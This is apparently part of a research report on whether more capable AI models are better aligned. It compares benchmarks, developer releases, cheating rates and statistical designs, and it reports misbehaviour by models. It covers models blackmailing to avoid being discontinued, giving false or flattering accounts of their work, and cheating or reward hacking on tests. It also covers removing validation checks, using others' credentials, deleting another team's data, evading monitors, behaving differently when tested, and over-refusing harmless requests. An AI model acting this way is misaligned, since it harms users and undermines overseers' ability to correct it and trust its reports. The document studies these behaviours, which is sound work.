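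The way testers choose hard items can also bias the comparison. Maple and colleagues ran about 12,000 prompts on 12 models and kept only those that drew unsafe answers from at least two. Within each type of harm, they preferred prompts that most models had answered safely, so that attacks had room to produce more unsafe answers. Two reviewers then picked the final 24 prompts for each type. This removes prompts that are too easy for every model, but the selected prompts reflect the weaknesses of those 12 models. Any of the 12 would tend to look worse than an equally safe model that wasn't used in the selection, because the prompts were chosen partly based on its failures.

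An adaptive test goes further by giving harder questions to models that do well and easier ones to models that do badly. Item response theory can then place all the models on one scale. Adaptive testing uses a limited number of questions efficiently, but it requires that some models have failed each question. If no model has failed a question, the tester knows only that it is easy for the models tested so far.

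Attackers can also try many versions of a prompt on one model until one works. Every model must then face the same number of attempts. A model that fails 1% of independent attempts has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 attempts, but only about a 10% chance in ten. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend fixing the number of attempts in advance.

A test that allows the same number of attack attempts on every model is still unfair if the attack was tuned to one of them. Maple and colleagues meant to exclude any model that had been used to create the attacks, but discovered after testing that they had included one, Qwen2.5-7B. They kept its results and warn that these may overstate how much safety it loses under attack.

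### More prompts and more answers

Testers can also make the existing test longer. They would need roughly 4,700 independent prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between failure rates of 1% and 0.5%. Asking the same 100 prompts repeatedly is easier, but whether it helps depends on how the model fails.

Suppose model X has a 1% chance of failing any prompt, while model Y always fails on one kind of request that makes up 1% of real use. Asking 100 prompts ten times each would almost certainly reveal failures in X. If none of those prompts is of the kind that Y fails on, repeating them will never reveal the problem, and only new prompts can. Repetition does measure random variation, which can be large on safety questions. Hägele and colleagues give an example in which Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different answer almost every time it was asked a question about being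 disconnected.

*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) repeatedly samples GPT-4o mini's responses to 100 harmful prompts and estimates the probability of refusal separately for each prompt. It starts from a weak assumption (a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior) that the model either nearly always refuses a given prompt or nearly always answers it. After r refusals in m attempts, the estimated probability of refusal is (r + 0.5) / (m + 1). Ten refusals in ten attempts give an estimated failure rate of 4.5%, and 100 in 100 give 0.5%. When no failure has occurred, these estimates depend only on the starting assumption and the number of attempts.

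Maple and colleagues found that language-model judges tended to mark safe answers as unsafe. If a judge did this to 1% of safe answers, a model with a true failure rate of 0.1% would appear to fail 1.1% of the time, and one with a true rate of 0.01% would appear to fail 1.01% of the time. The tenfold difference would almost disappear, and using more prompts would not restore it. When models score near the top of a benchmark, people need to check the answers that the judge marks as unsafe.

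### Checking for over-refusal

A model can get a perfect score on a test of harmful requests by refusing everything. An over-refusal check therefore adds harmless requests that look harmful, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. The check can distinguish between models with perfect refusal scores, because some of them will refuse the harmless requests too.

Wang and colleagues tested models on XSTest, which contains both harmful and harmless requests. Every model refused between 83% and 100% of the harmful requests, leaving little room to rank them. Refusal rates on the harmless requests varied more, with Claude 3 Haiku refusing 60%, o3-mini 30%, and the other models between 0% and 15%.

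The check also tests one explanation for the link between AgentHarm and jailbreak resistance, which is that models do well on both by refusing everything. If so, models with high AgentHarm safety should also refuse more harmless requests. Across 17 models, the correlation between AgentHarm safety and such refusals was −0.01 after adjusting for capability. This makes indiscriminate refusal a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because only two models refused harmless requests often and a sample of 17 could easily miss a moderate correlation.

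XSTest uses ordinary wording, so it can't detect a model that refuses anything written in the style of a jailbreak. Testers could check for this by putting harmless questions into the same jailbreak templates. If a model refused those too, it would have learned to recognise the template, and its perfect score on the harmful versions would be weaker evidence that it can recognise harmful requests.

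## Successive releases from one developer

Comparing successive models from one developer avoids the large differences between companies that distort a mixed leaderboard. Senior researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI have concluded from recent releases that alignment, or how reliably a model behaves as its developer intends, has improved along with capability. But a developer changes its training, tests and release standards between models, so a series of releases isn't a controlled experiment.

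### The claim that alignment is improving

In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, compares successive Claude models mainly through automated auditing. An auditing agent receives a scenario, such as a model facing imminent shutdown, and tries to get the target model to misbehave. A separate model judges the conversation. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) was much better aligned than Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) was better still. Leike adds that OpenAI's and Google's models improved around the same time, and that GPT-5.2 matched Opus 4.5. He calls the measure very imperfect but the best so far.

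The trend had looked different a few months earlier. Among the first models with heavy reinforcement learning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on programming tests, OpenAI's o1 showed high rates of deception in evaluations, and o3 often lied. Leike was worried enough to write an internal memo. Someone who studied only those models and their predecessors might well have concluded that alignment was getting worse as capability rose.

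Leike's main lesson from the later improvement is that simple interventions work very well, and he doesn't credit the improvement to capability. Models had been willing to blackmail people to avoid being discontinued, so his colleagues made fine-tuning examples, reinforcement learning prompts and synthetic data for a reward model to train this kind of behaviour away. From Sonnet 4.5 onwards, the rate of such behaviour was essentially zero. Leike also thinks it would be fairly easy to make an evil version of Claude that was just as smart. If he is right, capability doesn't determine how a model behaves, and the trend across Claude releases mainly reflects what Anthropic trained its models to do.

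Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, writes in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026) that "as models become more capable, they are also more aligned". He says this holds on several measures, including how well models follow their developer's written specification. The graphs show his intuitions rather than measurements, so the essay is informed opinion more than separate evidence.

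Both researchers also see limits to the progress. Leike describes current alignment work as "easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models produce. Barak lists dishonesty, resistance to attack and reward hacking (getting a high score without achieving the task's purpose) as unsolved problems. He is encouraged that models show little sign of scheming, because this lets developers use models to monitor one another. If models did scheme, he warns, even measuring alignment would be hard.

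### The case that current models are misaligned

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* disputes the optimistic view, drawing mostly on its author's experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. On large or hard-to-check tasks, the models often exaggerated what they had done, played down problems, or stopped early and claimed to have finished. On very difficult tasks with little supervision, they commonly cheated without making this clear. When the author asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published paper and test further ideas, it often skipped substantial parts and didn't mention this in its report. If asked directly whether it had followed all the instructions, it typically admitted at once that it hadn't.

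These observations don't contradict Leike's trend, because Opus 4.5 could do better than Opus 4 in the audits and still behave badly in long projects. The author also found Opus 4.6 less prone than Opus 4.5 to abandon tasks. But the essay gives no failure rates, and the author acknowledges using the models in unusual ways that make such failures more common. The author suggests several reasons why Anthropic's system cards give a better impression of the models than the author's own use does, including the unusual tasks, overfitting to Anthropic's metrics, and possibly a commercial incentive to understate problems.

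Redwood Research also found that runs that cheated sometimes achieved less but looked better to an AI reviewer. Automated auditing relies on AI judges, so if newer models are better at making bad work look good, their audit scores could improve without any change in conduct. A reader of Leike's post raised a related concern that, in automated research, closely related models may make the same mistakes and fail to catch one another's.

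The misbehaviour was more common when tasks pushed the models near the limits of their ability. That alone could make newer, more capable models cheat less on a fixed test. Suppose two models both cheat on 20% of tasks near their limits and on 2% of easier ones. If half the tasks in the test are near the older model's limit, it cheats 11% of the time. If only a tenth are near the newer model's limit, it cheats 3.8% of the time. But if users give the newer model harder work, so that half their tasks are near its limit, its rate rises to 11%.

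A larger context window can have a similar effect. Opus 4.5 tended to abandon work as it approached its limit of 200,000 tokens. Opus 4.6 has a limit of 1 million tokens and tended to stop at around 500,000 to 700,000. Redwood Research says the underlying behaviour improved too, but many users would have seen less early stopping anyway because their tasks finished before that point.

Its forecasts therefore assume that future models will be given tasks as hard for them as current tasks are for Opus. It gives a 70% chance that the problems will be greatly reduced within a year and a 45% chance that they will almost disappear. It predicts that similar problems will persist on tasks that even experts find very hard to check.

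### Fewer failures, more harm

A falling failure rate doesn't mean that the total risk is falling. A simple estimate of harm is:

expected harm = number of tasks × failure rate × average harm per failure

In this invented example, the newer model fails a quarter as often but causes 12.5 times as much harm.

| Invented model | Tasks per year | Failure rate | Average harm per failure | Expected harm |
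|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 1 million | 4% | $10 | $400,000 |
| Newer | 5 million | 1% | $100 | $5,000,000 |

Barak makes this argument without the formula. He thinks alignment is improving, but not fast enough to match the higher stakes of greater capability. The kind of failure can also change. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute report, lists among its main conclusions that more capable models hack rewards in more sophisticated ways. A pass-or-fail rate doesn't measure this change, because it counts crude and sophisticated hacks equally.

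Longer tasks also give a model more chances to fail. If an older model takes 10 actions per task and each has a 0.5% chance of being harmful, 4.9% of its tasks will include a harmful action. A newer model with a 0.1% chance per action but 100 actions per task will take a harmful action in 9.5% of its tasks. In its account of safety for long-running models, OpenAI argues that evaluations should match the length of real tasks and that monitors should consider where a whole sequence of actions is heading.

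Some failures do little damage because someone catches them in time. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI reports that the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. If a model's failure rate fell from 2% to 1% while the share of failures that monitors caught fell from 90% to 70%, undetected failures would rise from 0.2% to 0.3%. OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all external use of Astra with tools, so undetected failures could have risen or fallen overall.

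### What else changes between releases

At Anthropic, alignment researchers now help shape the models whose alignment they measure. Leike says automated auditing has guided their work on reducing misbehaviour, and his colleagues developed the training against blackmail. If this work increases from one release to the next, comparing releases can't separate its effect from that of capability.

Comparisons between OpenAI's recent models have the same problem. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI says it then trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably and to respect safety restrictions. In its safety overview, OpenAI also reports that Astra resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and mentions new training techniques for this purpose. Astra was also the more capable model, but the new training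 alone could explain the improvement.

The tests also change. In a December 2026 post on measuring alignment, OpenAI says it often turns newly discovered failures into fixed tests and tracks later models on them. It also gives auditing agents a lot of computing power to search for unknown failures. These agents have caught models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that blocked their progress, and inventing records to replace lost data without telling the user.

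Tests made from known failures can exaggerate progress. Suppose an older model fails in 100 kinds of situation. The developer finds 40 of them, makes a test for each and trains the next model until it passes them all. The score rises from 0% to 100%, but the tests don't cover the other 60 kinds, so the developer would have to measure separately whether the training reduced those failures too. OpenAI reports some encouraging evidence. It paused internal use of a long-running model after several incidents, and doing better on tests based on those incidents also "led to safer behavior once deployed in production".

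Better auditing, like a harder benchmark, can make a newer model look worse unless the developer also audits the old model the same way. Behavior in real use is harder to compare because users and tasks change, and because safeguards that block an action prevent the developer from seeing what the model would have done next.

### Models that never reach the public

Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI's next publicly released Astra model was GPT-6.2.

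Withholding a model from release can create a selection effect. If three successive models take unauthorised actions in 3%, 8% and 2.5% of tests, and the developer withholds the second, outsiders see only a small improvement from 3% to 2.5%. They miss the large decline in safety that came with the first step up in capability. That missing result is irrelevant to a buyer but matters to anyone asking whether capability tends to improve alignment.

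Developers also select among versions of a model before release. Leike says that early versions of Claude Opus 4 had record rates of deception, and that Anthropic reduced most of it before release. For Astra and similar models, OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that can block even internal use. A stricter standard would make later models look safer as a group, regardless of how capability affected the safety of the versions that failed.

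Alignment checks can miss serious problems. According to *Section 4a*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic spent 24 hours testing the model's alignment before making it available internally as an agent. About 12 assessments ran in parallel and found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals. The most concerning behaviours appeared only later, during monitored internal use.

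Some models also pass by chance. If a developer accepts a failure rate of up to 3% on a 200-item test, a model with a true rate of 4% will pass about 31% of the time. If the developer makes small changes that don't affect the true rate and tests again on new items, the chance of passing at least one of the two tests is about 52%. The published score will then tend to understate the released model's failure rate, and the error grows with the number of attempts.

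### What OpenAI reported about GPT-6.2

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the closely related GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. The company describes them in their system card as its most capable released models for cybersecurity. GPT-6.2 Astra was also OpenAI's first public model to reach the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, a measure of how much a model could contribute to AI research.

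Despite their greater capability, both models performed only about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, and they were more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work. Redwood Research has made a similar complaint about Claude. OpenAI also observed regressions in jailbreak resistance and adjusted how the models refuse high-risk requests. The released models' jailbreak resistance therefore depends partly on a correction made after testing, and a researcher who saw only the final scores could not tell how greater capability had affected resistance before that correction.

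GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor and was better at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests. This makes the similarity between the two models' alignment scores harder to interpret. The release shows that higher capability need not bring better alignment scores, even within one company, though a single release can't disprove a general trend.

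### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. OpenAI researchers use a broader term, metagaming, for reasoning about how a situation is graded, rewarded or overseen. OpenAI found that metagaming increased in o3 and newer models during some of the reinforcement learning meant to improve capabilities. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, add that evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. The training that makes a model more capable may therefore also change what its alignment score means.

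The size and direction of the error depend on how the model reacts when it recognises a test:

measured rate = (1 − a) × u + a × r

Here a is the share of test cases that the model recognises as tests, u is its rate of bad behaviour on the cases it doesn't recognise, and r is its rate on the cases it does. In this invented example, u is 10% for both models, so they would behave equally badly in real use.

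| Invented reaction to a recognised test | r | Older model, recognises 20% | Newer model, recognises 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaves better | 2% | 8.4% | 4.4% |
| Behaves worse | 20% | 12% | 17% |

Most concern has focused on the first row, where a model behaves well because it thinks someone is watching. Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra before release and, according to Transformer, concluded that because the model was more aware of being evaluated, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction.

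A result in OpenAI's December 2026 post fits the second row. Models that metagamed a lot respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. OpenAI's experiments suggest that the difference depends partly on what the model thinks the test is for. For instance, a model that believes it is being tested on skill might treat a warning as part of the puzzle, but it would have reason to take the warning seriously in a real company's system. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in production, so the test was useful for ranking them even though it overstated how often they ignored warnings there.

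Leike thinks evaluation awareness had only a minor effect on Anthropic's results. His team removed a dataset that had made Opus 4.5 much more aware of being tested, and the final model was less aware and less misaligned. If awareness had been hiding a lot of bad behaviour, reducing it should have made the model look more misaligned. This is useful evidence, but the dataset may have contributed to the misalignment directly, and other training may also have improved the model. Leike doesn't extend the conclusion to other companies' models.

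Measuring awareness is difficult too. Forkast reports that Apollo found GPT-5.6 Sol explicitly mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5 saved during development. The lower figure could mean that Sol recognised fewer tests or that it recognised them without mentioning it. Researchers can also look for signs of awareness in a model's internal activity, as Anthropic did for Opus 4.5.

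Using the same test for every release doesn't solve the problem, because more capable models recognise more of its questions as tests. OpenAI notes that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be obviously artificial to the next.

### Continuing the same real conversations

To make tests more realistic and comparable, OpenAI takes conversations from real use, removes identifying details and has different models continue from the same point. This removes error that could arise from users bringing different tasks to different models. It also makes the comparison more precise, because the models face the same situations.

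Suppose two models each continue the same 1,000 conversations. The older model misbehaves in 30 and the newer one in 18, and both misbehave in 12 of the same conversations. So only the older model misbehaves in 18 conversations, and only the newer one in 6. If the models were equally safe, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. If each model had instead received a separate random sample of 1,000 conversations, a gap at least as large as the one between 30 and 18 would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

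Tasks that involve tools are harder to continue because the new model may take an action that the original didn't. OpenAI has another language model simulate the tool's response, using a snapshot of the original code repository and a record of the earlier tool calls. More capable models are better at noticing inconsistencies in these responses, which can reveal that the environment isn't real, so OpenAI still needs to check the results against live use.

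If the earlier turns in a starting conversation came from an older model, a newer model has to continue from choices it might never have made. Old conversations also leave out the harder tasks that people bring to a more capable product, which is where Redwood Research would expect the most trouble. Rare failures may not appear at all. The method can show that one release behaves better than another in the same situations, but not whether capability or training caused the difference.

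### Gray Swan's comparison across developers

An outside tester can check whether a developer's favourable results hold on questions someone else wrote. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, with 17 benchmarks whose test items are private. One benchmark measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. It has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times, according to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026). In one case, an agent asked to free up space in a shared file store deleted 9,100 MB that another team was still using.

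Gray Swan tested 20 models. The table combines rates from its tracker with other rates from the same test, reported in Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
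| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The rates alone can't show whether stronger models cheat less. Testing that would require capability scores for all 20 models, measured in the same way. Even then, the seven lowest rates all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic models, so any link with capability could come from those two companies' training. The few capability comparisons available don't settle the question. Epoch AI's capability index puts Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra almost level, although their cheating rates are 4.1% and 0.8%. On OpenAI's version of the index, GPT-6.2 Sol is only slightly behind GPT-6.2 Astra, and the two cheat about equally often.

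Small differences near the top of the table mean little. Each rate is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%. A single scenario could therefore account for the entire gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and the two Claude models, but not for the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%. Models from one company can also differ widely, with Google's ranging from 8.0% to 62.8%.

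A second benchmark, CheatBench from the Center for AI Safety, gives a different order. It measures how often agents take forbidden shortcuts. According to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate, at 11%, followed by Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 39%. Gemini and DeepSeek models reached 75% and Grok 78%. Any OpenAI model in that comparison must therefore have cheated at least 39% of the time, far more than the roughly 1% that Gray Swan found for GPT-6.2. The two tests may have used different OpenAI models, and they don't count the same things as cheating. Opus 5.5 cheated much less than Grok in both, but the developer whose models cheated least was different in each.

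Gray Swan also has business ties to the companies it tests. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* reports that its clients include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and that its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. The client relationships can't easily explain the ranking, since Google and xAI have the highest rates in the table. Kolter's board seat is a tie to OpenAI alone, which makes independent replication of OpenAI's low rates more valuable.

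Google's models do much better on the tracker's prompt injection test. Attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% against Gemini 4 Carbon, compared with 94.3% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Google's standing among developers therefore depends heavily on whether the test measures cheating or resistance to attack.

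## Study designs that can separate capability from training

Gray Swan's cheating rates would be easier to interpret alongside a capability score and a training record for each of its 20 models. An analyst could then use regression to compare models that differ in capability but have similar training records. But regression can adjust only for measured differences, and adjusting for the wrong ones can make the estimate worse.

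### A regression with an intercept for each developer

For models from several developers, the equation is:

safety = a_d + b × capability + c × effort + t × date + error

- a_d is the intercept for developer d, a constant that applies to all of that developer's models. It covers anything the developer does in the same way every time, such as following one refusal policy.
- b is the change in safety per point of capability, among models with the same developer, effort and date. This is the number the analyst wants.
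- c is the change in safety per unit of post-training effort, such as a thousand RLHF steps.
- t is the change per year of release date. It covers gradual changes across the industry, such as growing exposure to public tests.
- The error is everything else that affects the score, including chance. If anything in it rises or falls with capability, b will be wrong.

The invented developers A and B illustrate the effect of the intercepts. Safety training is equal within each company and the example has no dates, so the equation reduces to the intercepts a_d and the slope b. The slope can be found by first subtracting each developer's averages from its models' scores. A's models average 50 for capability and 57 for safety, and B's average 80 and 82. After subtraction, each company has one model 10 points below average in capability and 3 above in safety, one exactly average, and one 10 above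 and 3 below. The slope is the sum of the products of the capability and safety differences, divided by the sum of the squared capability differences, or −120/400 = −0.3. This matches the true slope in the example, while the slope from the pooled data was +0.57.

The intercepts are 72 for A and 106 for B. We know that the 34-point gap comes from heavier safety training only because we built the example that way. With real developers, the gap would include the effects of everything else that B does consistently and A doesn't. A developer with only one model in the data contributes nothing to the slope, because its intercept can fit that model perfectly.

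### What happens when effort is left out

Developer intercepts can't correct for differences in post-training effort between models from the same developer. Suppose a company's models lose 0.1 safety points for each point of capability and gain 0.5 for each unit of effort, and the company puts in 0.6 more units of effort for each extra point of capability. A model that is 10 points more capable then gets 6 more units of effort. It loses 1 safety point from capability and gains 3 from effort, so it scores 2 points higher.

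An analyst with no figures for effort would see only the net result:

estimated slope = true slope + effect of effort on safety × slope of effort on capability

estimated slope = −0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = +0.2

Statisticians call the extra 0.3 omitted-variable bias. Collecting more models wouldn't reduce it and would make the analyst more confident in the wrong answer. The same formula applies to the full equation, but it uses the slope of effort on capability among models with the same developer and date.

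An analyst can also use the formula to work out how much effort would have to rise with capability to explain the whole slope. If the slope is +0.2 and the analyst thinks each unit of effort adds 0.5 points, effort would have to rise by 0.4 units per point of capability. People who know the industry can then judge whether that is plausible.

### Three problems with adjustment

The most obvious problem is that developers of closed models don't publish how much post-training they do. Analysts can substitute something public, such as the release date, but this removes only part of the bias. If half of the substitute's variation among equally capable models is noise, adjusting for it removes half of the 0.3 bias and leaves an estimated slope of +0.05, which still has the wrong sign. Even an exact count of post-training steps may not be enough, since OpenAI's trait-training experiment showed that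 the effect depends on what the training rewards.

A noisy capability score also biases results, especially estimates of whether safety training works. Suppose that safety rises 10 points for each standard deviation of true capability, and that safety-training effort has no effect. Suppose also that effort has a correlation of 0.7 with true capability, and that 20% of the variance in the capability score is noise. A regression on the score and effort would then give 6.7 points for capability and 2.3 for a standard deviation of effort. The training appears to work because effort is correlated with differences in capability that the noisy score misses.

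Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, studied this problem with simulations based on social science. False positives were most common in large samples with moderately reliable measures, where their rate sometimes approached 100%. They recommend structural equation models, which estimate measurement error along with the effects. Longer capability tests would reduce random error, and giving every model the same practice before testing (train-before-test) would reduce differences in familiarity. Neither would help if the score measured the wrong skill, such as exam knowledge in a study of agents.

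Adjustment can also remove a real effect. If the company in the example spends more effort on a model because the model is more capable, effort is a mediator. The slope of +0.2 is then the correct total effect, the sum of a direct effect of −0.1 and an effect of +0.3 through effort. Adjusting for effort gives −0.1, which is the effect of greater capability when training is unchanged. That figure would mislead someone predicting the safety of the company's next product.

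As with Simpson's paradox, an analyst can't tell from the data alone which figure to use. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* points out that a confounder and a mediator can produce exactly the same correlations, so the analyst has to know how developers decide how much to train a model.

Adjusting for every available variable is therefore a mistake. *Not always towards the null* cites a review of health studies with several risk factors, in which about seven in ten adjusted each factor for all the others. The resulting error can make an effect look larger or smaller. If capability lowered safety by 0.1 directly and raised it by 0.05 through effort, the total effect would be −0.05, but adjusting for effort would double the estimate to −0.1.

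The same article warns against adjusting for a collider, which is a variable that both the supposed cause and the outcome influence. A developer's decision to release a model can be a collider. If a company releases only models that are either very capable or very safe, the less capable models it releases will all be very safe. Capability and safety will then seem negatively correlated among released models, even if they are unrelated among all the models the company trained.

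A single regression may also be unable to estimate the effects of both capability and post-training effort. *The curse of dimensionality*, a study of childhood diarrhoea in Kenya, explains that if one cause confounds the effect of another, the second is a mediator of the first. This applies here because post-training can raise capability, as it did in OpenAI's experiment. An analyst should include effort when estimating the effect of capability, but needs a separate regression without capability to estimate the total effect of effort.

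### Observational scaling laws

A scaling law is an equation that predicts a model's performance from its size or training compute. Researchers usually fit one by training a single family at several sizes, which is expensive. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, instead used existing models from many families. Their method has two steps:

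capability = θ_f × log(training compute) + ν_f

log-odds of success on a task = β × capability + α

The subscript f means θ and ν differ between families, because some developers get more capability from the same compute. β and α have no subscript, so the method assumes that equally capable models do equally well on the task, whoever built them. Capability here means the first three principal components of scores on eight benchmarks.

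Across 77 base models from 21 families, the first component explained nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and the first three together explained about 97%. Within each family with a consistent training recipe, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute (R² above 0.9).

The team then fitted the equations to the 47 models with no more training compute than Llama 2 7B and used them to predict the results of the 30 models trained with more. For tasks on which performance had seemed to jump suddenly with scale, these predictions were much more accurate than predictions from compute alone. In a separate test on chat models, the method predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from the results of weaker models.

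On safety tests, β and α are probably not the same for every developer. In Wang and colleagues' audit, similarly capable models from different developers got very different safety scores. Researchers could let α differ by developer, which is equivalent to adding developer intercepts. When TruthfulQA is the outcome, they should also remove it from the eight benchmarks in the capability measure. Ruan and colleagues similarly removed a mathematics benchmark before predicting arithmetic.

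Accurate predictions don't prove that capability causes the outcome. If the company in the earlier example kept adding 0.6 units of effort per point of capability, the slope of +0.2 would predict the outcome for its next model very well. The predictions would fail as soon as the company stopped increasing its effort.

The part of the method best suited to safety is its evaluation of techniques for improving a model. To study chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason before answering, the team fitted one curve to results with the prompting and another to results without it. The gap between the curves showed how the benefit changed with capability. Researchers could study safety training the same way, by applying a fixed course of it to base models of different strengths and testing each model before and after. They might not need many models, because a well-chosen set of 12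 reproduced the curves from all 47. But post-training 12 models costs far more than prompting them.

### Controlling for the base model

Thousands of public models are fine-tuned versions of a few base models. Two skills may be correlated across these models simply because some started from a stronger base. Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, treat the base model as a common confounder and look for causal links between skills among models with the same base.

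The study started with 4,576 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which covers six benchmarks, and worked out the base model for 3,360 of them. Its method first finds statistically independent sources of variation among the versions of each base model. It then searches for a set of underlying capabilities, ordered so that each depends only on those before it. The links between capabilities can differ in strength from one base model to another, but the relationship between capabilities and benchmark scores must stay the same.

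In the results for versions of Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 14B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, general problem-solving influenced instruction following, which influenced advanced mathematics.

The team tested the second link by fine-tuning models on instruction-following data and measuring their accuracy on hard mathematics questions.

| Base model | Mathematics before | Mathematics after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 23% | 28% |
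| Qwen2.5 14B | 29% | 32% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5% | 5% |
| Gemma 2 9B (not one of the four) | 13% | 12% |

Only the Qwen models improved. This fits Jin and colleagues' model, since they had found a stronger link in Qwen than in Llama, but the experimental support therefore comes from one family. The link from general problem-solving to instruction following is less well supported. In a 2025 blog post with the same title, the team reports that when they added two smaller base models, the first capability came to represent a trade-off between general reasoning and instruction following.

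The method also assumes that the sources of variation are nearly independent within each base model. A skilled fine-tuner may improve instruction following and mathematics separately, which would make the two look causally linked. The team also left out Qwen2 7B after finding that the causal model fitted better without it, so the four base models weren't chosen in advance.

None of the six benchmarks tests safety, but comparing fine-tuned versions of the same base model would also work with safety data. This design is better suited to studying training than capability, because all the versions have the same size and pre-training. Differences between them can show the effects of fine-tuning, but not those of a larger pre-training run.

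### Trends within a family and across a population

Two scores can fall together, rise together or move in opposite directions depending on which models an analyst compares. Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, distinguishes two measures of how scores are related. Local coupling follows one family as it grows:

local coupling = change in TruthfulQA score / change in HellaSwag score, from one model size to the next

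Population coupling is the ordinary correlation between scores across many models. In the Pythia family of eight models, ranging from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, TruthfulQA scores fell as HellaSwag scores rose, with a correlation of −0.989. Across larger models from several families, the correlation was above +0.78. A trend across many models therefore needn't hold within a particular family of small models.

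Differences between developers can also weaken a correlation without reversing it. In *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026), Amin compares programming and science scores, neither of which measures safety, for 34 models from ten developers. The overall correlation was +0.72, but it was above +0.87 within each developer that had at least four models. The slopes ranged from 0.23 science points per programming point at DeepSeek to 1.15 at Google. These figures come from a few successive releases per company, and most of the scores are self-reported. Training also changed between releases, so the figures can't isolate the effect of one skill on another.

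In *Lying Is Just a Phase*, Amin argues that reasoning and truthfulness compete in small models but start to reinforce each other above a critical size, about 3.5 billion parameters for Pythia. Other researchers had already found that truthfulness scores can fall with size and later recover, so the general pattern is credible, but the evidence for a sharp transition is weaker.

- The 95% interval for Pythia's critical size runs from 2.9 billion to 13.4 billion parameters, beyond the largest Pythia model. A correlation of −0.989 across all eight models also leaves little room for a reversal within the family.
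- Amin presents the OLMo family as independent confirmation, because its local coupling was exactly zero between 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. But Amin also used OLMo to set the boundary it is supposed to confirm. TruthfulQA has only 817 questions, so chance error could put the true coupling anywhere from about −0.3 to +0.3.
- Dividing both scores by the model's width turned the negative correlations positive in five families. If two scores stayed constant while width doubled, both results would halve and appear to move together. Amin acknowledges this problem and offers a separate measurement of the models' output layers as support.
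- Multiple-choice TruthfulQA doesn't measure lying. A very small model may avoid a popular misconception because it has never learned it.

Amin also measures coupling in one 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, meaning the similarity between the model's internal activity on reasoning prompts and on truthfulness prompts. Coupling was 0.871 before post-training and 0.952 after, and Amin estimates that pre-training contributes about ten times as much to it as RLHF. RLHF may still have a large effect on behaviour, since post-training greatly reduced unsafe answers in Latif and colleagues' tests of Olmo 3.

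### Ranking the designs

The designs below run from weakest to strongest as evidence about the effect of capability when training is unchanged.

| Design | What it can establish | What could still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation across all developers | whether more capable products score better | any difference between developers or dates |
| Regression with developer intercepts | whether the link survives adjustment for recorded differences | unrecorded effort, noisy scores, adjusting for a mediator |
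| Several sizes from one family | whether safety changes with size under a similar recipe | small samples, training that suits some sizes better |
| Several sizes, each tested before and after the same safety training | whether training helps larger models more | differences in learning rate or feedback quality |
| Randomised training with repeated runs | the effect of each factor the developer varies, and of their combination | other effects of the method used to raise capability |

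Comparing several versions of one base model doesn't fit neatly into this order. It is strong evidence about post-training but says little about scale.

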